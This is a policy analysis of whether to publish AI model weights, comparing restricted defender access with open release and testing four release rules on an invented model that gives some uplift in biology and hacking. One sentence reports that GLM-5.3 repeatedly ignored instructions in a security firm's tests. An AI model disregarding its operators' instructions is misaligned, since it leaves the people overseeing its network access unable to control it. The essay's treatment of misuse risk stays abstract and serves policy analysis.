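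The remaining disagreement is partly about how much harm counts as a disaster. Lambert pointed out that Epoch's Firefox attack would be only one step in a real crime, since the attacker would still have to bring victims to the web page. Lambert also took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. Someone who runs a small hospital's network might see those reports differently. Lambert does not weigh the harm against a measured benefit, so "fine" can mean only that the harm was bearable.

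### Restricted access for defenders

The strongest answer to the objection is that defenders can use a model without its weights being public. The main example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. This approach works especially well for widely used software, because one maintainer's patch protects all its users, including those Anthropic did not admit to the project.

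The simplified calculation can compare the two approaches. As an invented example, suppose that the new model raises a side's chance of finding each flaw from 50% to 90%, and that a program still has five flaws.

| Situation | Attacker finds each flaw | Defender finds each flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access, admitted defender | 50% | 90% | 22.6% |
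| Restricted access, excluded defender | 50% | 50% | 76.3% |
| Open weights | 90% | 90% | 37.6% |
| Attackers get a similar model, defender still excluded | 90% | 50% | 95.0% |

Restricted access is the safest option for defenders who are admitted, but those who are excluded would be safer with open weights. If all programs matter equally, restricted access has a lower average risk than open weights only when admitted defenders look after more than about 72% of programs. Restricted access also becomes more dangerous for outsiders once attackers get a similar model elsewhere, so a developer who restricts access needs to admit more defenders or repair the software outsiders depend on before then.

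Admission has been slow and partly political. According to Lawfare, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 companies. OpenAI was more open, loosening its safeguards for people and businesses that could prove their identity and show they were legitimate defenders. Saxe's *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* argues that restrictions also hinder the start-ups and independent researchers who invent new defences. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the present approach excessive and probably counterproductive for long-term security. Neither piece gives the number of useful defenders excluded, which is needed for the comparison.

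A defender who has been granted access to a model can lose it. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* connects the appeal of open models with the US government's order of June 2026, after which Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. A company that had built its security around that model would have had to find a replacement immediately. Defenders can depend on weights they have already downloaded because nobody can withdraw them, although this permanence also makes a release dangerous.

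Refusals are easier to solve. Hugging Face's staff needed help during an emergency, when they had no time to persuade a provider that they were honest. A provider could vet security teams in advance and relax its safeguards for them, much as OpenAI has done. Hugging Face similarly advises defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident.

Open models cost less to use, but their advantage is less clear than their supporters suggest. On a set of economically useful tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 60 at an average cost of $0.68 per task, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. Defenders can get much of that saving through Z.ai's hosted service, without the weights. Many small organisations could not run such a model privately, so they would have to rent it from a hosting company and send their data there.

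Defenders would also need to supervise the model. According to AsiaOne, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of its tests. That is a serious fault in a program with access to a company's network. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* recommends specifying agents' actions beforehand and requiring human approval for certain steps, which gives up some speed for control.

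Confidentiality is the hardest problem for restricted access. An intrusion log may contain passwords, customer records and details of unpatched vulnerabilities, and a defender who sends it to a hosted model has to trust the provider with all of it. The provider can promise not to keep the data, but then it gives up part of the monitoring that justified closed access. It could instead install the model on the customer's hardware, but then the weights could be stolen from there too.

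A developer can also widen access in steps. In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, the newsletter mtslive suggests that a model like Mythos 5 might go first to the Glasswing partners, then to all security teams once engineers have repaired the most important software, and eventually to the public with light safeguards. Or a developer can publish narrower tools. The Next Web reports that Cisco has released Antares, a family of open-weight models that look for flaws in code. Such a model gives small teams some of what they want from GLM-5.3, including privacy, and should help attackers less as long as it cannot also build attacks.

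## Four release rules applied to the same model

A developer who has estimated the number of attackers, their uplift and the gains to defenders still needs a rule for turning those estimates into a decision. Four possible rules use different amounts of this information:

- Under the capability rule, the developer withholds the weights if people in any tier could cause severe harm with the model.
- Under a capability-intention matrix, the developer ranks possible attackers by both ability and hostility, and withholds the weights if a release would make any hostile actor highly capable.
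- Under the net-harm rule, the developer adds up the harm attackers would do with the model's help, subtracts the harm defenders would prevent with it, and publishes only if the defenders' total is larger.
- Under the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026, the developer weighs the deployment environment, the sources of threat, the model's capability and society's resilience together, and places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.

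This section applies the four rules to a hypothetical model to show how they differ. The model gives a million people some help with biological weapons and some help with hacking. Harm is measured in arbitrary units that are the same for both fields, and uplift is the gain over the best tool an attacker could otherwise get.

| Input | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| People the model helps | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
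| Rate of harmful intention, per year | One in a million | One in a thousand |
| Uplift, added to the chance of success | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| Harm per successful attack | 10,000,000 units | 1,000 units |
| Harm that defenders prevent with the model, per year | 1,000 units | 60,000 units |

### The capability rule

To apply the capability rule, the developer has to define severe harm, and two American state laws offer a definition. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to reduce risks that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In California, the damage threshold applies to property damage from a single incident, not a year's total.

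Suppose the developer withholds the weights of any model that could help someone cause more than 1,000,000 units of harm in one incident. A successful biological attack would cause ten times that much, so the developer withholds the weights. A successful hack would cause only 1,000 units, so the rule would allow the release of a model that helped only with hacking, however many such attacks there were.

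The share of people who intend harm does not affect this result. If only one person in a billion wanted to start an epidemic, the developer would still withhold the weights. Read literally, the rule also ignores uplift, because a virologist who can already make the pathogen could make it "with the model" too. A sensible version would count only harm that people could not have caused without the model.

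Companies' policies already differ on this point. OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking depends on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help would add expected harm "at severe scale". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

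### A matrix of capability and intention

Counter-terrorism analysts often rank groups on both capability and intention. *Assessing the Dynamic Terrorist Threat* (Cragin and Daly, 2004), written for the US Air Force, rated al-Qaeda, Lebanon's Hizballah and Colombia's FARC guerrillas high on both. Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers were highly capable but had shown little hostility to the United States. The South-East Asian group Jemaah Islamiya was willing to attack Americans abroad but could not carry out large operations. A ranking by capability alone would have put the Tamil Tigers above Jemaah Islamiya.

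Groups like Jemaah Islamiya matter most for a release decision because they already want to do harm and lack only the means. A developer could use the matrix to look for hostile groups that the model would make much more capable.

The method works less well when nobody knows who the attackers are. In *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, Vandepeer (2011) argues that agencies used capability and intent to assess clearly defined states during the Cold War, and that this approach is too simple for shifting, poorly defined groups. The people who might download a model are an even less defined group than a terrorist network.

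In the invented case, the release decision depends on how the planner groups people. If the planner enters the million people as one population, its average hostility is very low in both fields, so the developer publishes the weights. If the planner enters the hostile people separately, they rank high on intention. The model also makes them more capable, and if the planner therefore rates their capability as high, the developer withholds the weights.

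Either way, the matrix does not distinguish one expected biological attacker from a thousand hackers, or an epidemic from a stolen password. A planner could add columns for the number of people and the size of the harm. RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment* adds access to targets, which scattered individuals may have more of than large groups. But a planner who adds enough columns is collecting most of the inputs for the net-harm rule.

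### Expected net harm

The net-harm rule uses this formula:

net harm = Σ (*N* × *q* × *u* × *h*) − *D*

Σ denotes the sum over every group of people the model helps. *N* is the number of people in the group, *q* is the share of them who intend harm after the release, *u* is their uplift and *h* is the harm per success. *D* is the harm defenders prevent with the model. The calculation below assumes each attacker makes one attempt a year.

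In biology, a million people with an annual attempt rate of one in a million make one expected attempt a year. An uplift of one percentage point adds 0.01 expected successes, which is 100,000 units of harm at 10,000,000 units per success. Defenders prevent 1,000 units, so the net harm is 99,000 units.

In hacking, the same number of people includes 1,000 attackers and leads to 50 additional successful attacks, which cause 50,000 units of harm. Defenders prevent 60,000 units, so publishing a model that helped only with hacking would reduce harm by 10,000 units a year.

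*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a similar calculation for a single biological threat. Its inputs are the expected number of attempts, the damage per success, and the chance of success with and without an AI assistant. That chance depends on how long the attacker works, because a model may help someone who works for six months much more than someone who gives up after three weeks.

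The developer has to calculate the added harm for each group separately because averages can hide a link between hostility and uplift. Suppose that 10,000 of the million people are specialists who account for half of the expected biological attempts and gain five percentage points from the model. If everyone else gains 0.96 points, the average uplift is still about one point and the expected number of attempts is still one a year. But the added harm is 298,000 units, almost three times the original figure, because the people who gain the most are also the most likely to attack.

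### Adding the two fields together

A developer that hosts its model can block biology questions and still answer questions about hacking. It cannot publish the weights for only one field, because they contain what the model learned about both, and users can remove the model's refusals. The developer therefore has to add the results for the two fields.

| Case | Biology | Hacking | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
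| Original inputs | 99,000 | −10,000 | 89,000 |
| Biology intention rate of one in 10 million | 9,000 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Biology intention rate of one in 100 million | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Defenders prevent a fifth less harm from hacking | 99,000 | 2,000 | 101,000 |
| Filtering removes 95% of the biology uplift and all of the biology defence | 5,000 | −10,000 | −5,000 |

A negative figure means that the release prevents more harm than it adds. The biology result, taken by itself, would hold even if the rate of harmful intent were almost a hundred times lower. The hacking result is much more fragile. It would reverse if defenders prevented a fifth less harm than the developer expected, or if one person in 800 turned to hacking instead of one in 1,000.

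The result for the whole model is less robust than the biology result, because the benefit in hacking offsets some of the harm. It reverses if the biology intention rate falls about ninefold, which is a small margin for a number that nobody can measure well. The rate Righetti derived from past cases, about one in 100 million, would be low enough to favour release.

These are yearly figures, and the model's effects may last longer in one field than the other. Suppose the model's help with biology stays useful for ten years, but hacking attackers and defenders both switch to better models after six months. Publishing would then add 990,000 units of net harm in biology and prevent 5,000 in hacking. The biology intention rate would have to fall by a factor of about 67 to reverse the overall result.

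Experience after the release would not help much either, because a developer could see good results for decades even if publishing was the wrong decision. With the original inputs, the model causes an additional epidemic in about one year in a hundred. In a typical year without one, defenders prevent 61,000 units of harm and hackers add 50,000, so publishing looks like a success.

### Removing hazardous training data

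The developer may be able to change the model instead of choosing between its benefits and its dangers. Tse and colleagues describe filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences, because a user cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned. They cite studies in which filtered models resisted harmful retraining far better than models patched after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

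In the invented case, filtering would have to remove about 90% of the biology uplift to make the whole model safe enough to publish. If it removed 95%, along with all of the model's benefit to biological defence, the release would save 5,000 units a year, as shown in the last row of the table.

An attacker can still give the filtered model the missing information, for example by connecting it to a collection of scientific papers. If this restored a fifth of the lost uplift, the biological harm would rise from 5,000 units to 24,000, and the model as a whole would again do net harm of 14,000 units. Tse and colleagues also note that researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities, so a developer may remove the wrong material. A developer would need to test the filtered model with access to such papers before relying on the 5,000-unit figure.

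Filtering looks less promising for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still close to the frontier after Moonshot tried to filter out hacking data, and successful filtering would also make the model less useful to defenders. If filtering halved both attackers' and defenders' gains in the invented case, the yearly benefit would fall from 10,000 units to 5,000.

Another approach would come closer to releasing weights for one field only. Some researchers are trying to confine selected abilities to separate modules during training, so that a developer could leave those modules out of the published version. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

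### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework covers more than the capability rule. Its four dimensions are the conditions in which people will run the model, the people or events that could lead it to cause harm, what the model makes possible, and society's ability to withstand and recover from damage. The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that risk society can absorb. The framework does not combine the dimensions into one number, and Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate pass mark for each.

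The judgement places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while testing continues. In the red zone, the model has crossed a "red line", meaning an unacceptable outcome, and the developer suspends the release. A companion framework defines the red lines separately for fields such as biology and hacking.

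The invented model would probably be red or yellow for biology, because its users would be beyond the developer's control, every type of attacker could get it, and society has few quick defences against a new pathogen. The developer would still have to decide whether one percentage point of uplift crosses the biological red line. The model would probably be yellow or green for hacking, because defenders prevent more harm than attackers add.

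A red rating in biology stops the whole release, whatever the benefits in hacking. Under the net-harm rule, a large enough benefit in one field can make up for harm in another. If defenders prevented 160,000 units of harm from hacking instead of 60,000, the invented model would reduce total harm by 11,000 units a year, and the developer would publish it, but a red line would still block it. Some people would accept a small chance of an epidemic in return for about 110 fewer break-ins a year, and others would refuse any such exchange. The net-harm rule settles that disagreement in advance by measuring both harms in the same units.

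The framework lists malicious users as a threat source, but it sorts potential users by their skills and resources, much as RAND's tiers do. It does not require an estimate of how many of them would attack, so the biology intention rate could fall a thousandfold without changing the zone.

Resilience is also hard to apply to a published model. Tse and colleagues write that the same capability can be above the threshold in one society and below it in a more resilient one. Anyone in the world can download the weights, so a developer that judges resilience by its own country's hospitals and security teams may underestimate the danger elsewhere.

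The yellow zone's staged release helps only if defenders use the head start. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a selected defender has the model working before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With a one-year head start, that chance is only 11% if defenders take two years on average to put the model to use and attackers need three months to find a substitute. It rises to about 70% with Commey's baseline figures of about five months for defenders and just over a year for attackers.

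Z.AI helped write the framework, which cites the staged release of Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. That is a reason to have someone other than the developer choose the zone.

The four rules give these results for the invented model:

| Rule | Biology alone | Hacking alone | Whole model | Whole model if the biology intention rate is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability rule | Withhold | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
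| Capability-intention matrix | Depends on how the planner groups people | Depends on how the planner groups people | Depends on how the planner groups people | Still depends on the grouping |
| Net-harm rule | Withhold | Publish | Withhold | Publish |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | Red or yellow | Yellow or green | Red or yellow | Probably unchanged |

### Measured capabilities and invented rates

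The best argument for the capability rule is that evaluators can test capability and other laboratories can repeat the tests. Nobody can measure how many people will want to start an epidemic.

The net-harm rule can make a guess look like a measurement. In the invented case, changing the biology intention rate from one in a million to one in 10 million turns a net harm of 89,000 units into a net benefit of 1,000, and no available evidence would show which rate is right. A developer could choose the lower rate to justify publishing, and a competitor could choose the higher one to oppose it. The capability rule is harder to manipulate in this way, although a developer can still choose a convenient definition of severe harm.

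More elaborate models have the same weakness. Closed access was the best policy in 7.7% of the combinations when Commey used narrow ranges for the uncertain inputs, and in 32.3% with wide ranges. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes its numbers for hacking as illustrative and concludes that the evidence on biology is too thin to support a numerical threshold.

But capability tests are also less conclusive than the rule requires. A developer publishing under a strict version of the rule has to show that nobody could cause severe harm with the model. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced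 state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models can call for different decisions. One might be the first of its kind, while the other might have a substitute that attackers already have but defenders lack. A developer can accept this and still use capability tests to decide which models need closer study.

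### Preparing only for the worst case

The capability rule resembles maximin, the decision-theory rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin is suited to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) considers whether governments should use maximin for new technologies, including AI.

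Sunstein reviews three conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was reasonable: the chooser cannot estimate the probabilities, cares little about what the cautious option gives up, and would find the worst outcome of the other options unacceptable. Because of the risk of an epidemic, the invented model arguably meets the first and third conditions. It does not meet the second, because withholding the weights leaves defenders unable to prevent 61,000 units of harm a year.

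Maximin can also forbid nearly any release, because someone can usually imagine a route from a capable model to a disaster. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends a version of the rule, therefore limits it to realistic threats. That limit makes the rule more usable, but as Sunstein notes, dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves judging its probability. For deliberate misuse, that includes judging whether anyone would try.

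The security expert Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, objects that worst-case reasoning covers "only half of the cost-benefit equation". It also requires anyone who proposes a change to prove that the worst case cannot happen, which is impossible. And it can support either side of an argument. A nuclear power plant could melt down, but without it a country could run short of electricity. Similarly, an opponent of release can imagine an epidemic, and a supporter can imagine a hospital losing its computers because its security team had no capable model.

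Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes a related criticism of the principle that the law should regulate an activity even without proof that it is likely to do significant harm. He calls a strong version of this principle "literally paralyzing" because every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk. In the invented case with a biology intention rate of one in a billion, following the capability rule would allow 10,900 units of harm a year that a release would have prevented.

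Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, says the maximin rule is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation but lists situations in which it is attractive. In one, the worst outcome is very improbable but so bad that an ordinary expected-value calculation already favours preventing it. The invented model with its original inputs fits that description, so the capability rule and the net-harm rule agree there. Sunstein also thinks strong protection is reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be unwise.

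Sunstein's 2024 article also describes breakeven analysis, which helps when people can agree on a range but not on a single number. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a government can adopt it without knowing where in that range the benefits fall.

A developer can do the same with the rate of harmful intention. The invented model breaks even at a biology rate of about one in 9 million. If experts disagreed about the rate but all put it above one in 5 million, they would all advise against publishing. If their estimates ran from one in 100 million to one in a million, breakeven analysis would not settle whether to publish, but it would show them which disagreement to work on. This is a better use of the formula than reporting a net harm of exactly 89,000 units, because experts need only judge whether the rate is above or below breakeven.

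### Evidence for each rule

The rules need different evidence, some of which developers cannot collect by themselves.

| Evidence | Rules that need it | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do after someone removes its safeguards | All four | Developers, government AI institutes, outside auditors |
| How much the model improves people's chances of success | Net-harm rule, and a sensible version of the capability rule | Researchers who run trials with and without the model |
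| How many people would attempt harm | Matrix and net-harm rule | Police and intelligence agencies |
| How much harm a success would do | Capability rule, net-harm rule and framework | Epidemiologists, insurers, surveys of victims |
| How much harm defenders would prevent | Net-harm rule and framework | Software maintainers, hospitals, firms that investigate attacks |
| How quickly society could respond and recover | Framework | Governments, DNA suppliers, operators of power and water systems |

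To assess capability, Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to the weights, because questioning a model through its normal interface gives only a lower bound on what it can do.

Trials can measure uplift more directly. Zhang describes one from March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, in which novices with access to several AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who could only search the internet. But the trial tested knowledge, and a developer applying the net-harm rule needs to know how often people would succeed with a real attack.

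Even the harm done by familiar crimes is uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* relies on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. A developer that counted only reported losses would greatly underestimate *h* for hacking, and probably *D*, since both depend on what an attack costs its victims.

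Intelligence agencies have the best chance of improving the estimates of intention. Özcan and colleagues suggest pairing them with government AI institutes, which could use classified information in their evaluations and guide developers without revealing the underlying cases. For expert advice on particular weapons, they point to the scientific board that advises the international body enforcing the chemical weapons ban.

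Developers mostly judge their own releases. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models similar to gpt-oss within weeks of its release but did not present comparable tests. A government institute could require such tests and publish a range of intention rates for every developer to use. The range would still be wide, but a developer could no longer choose the rate that favoured its model.
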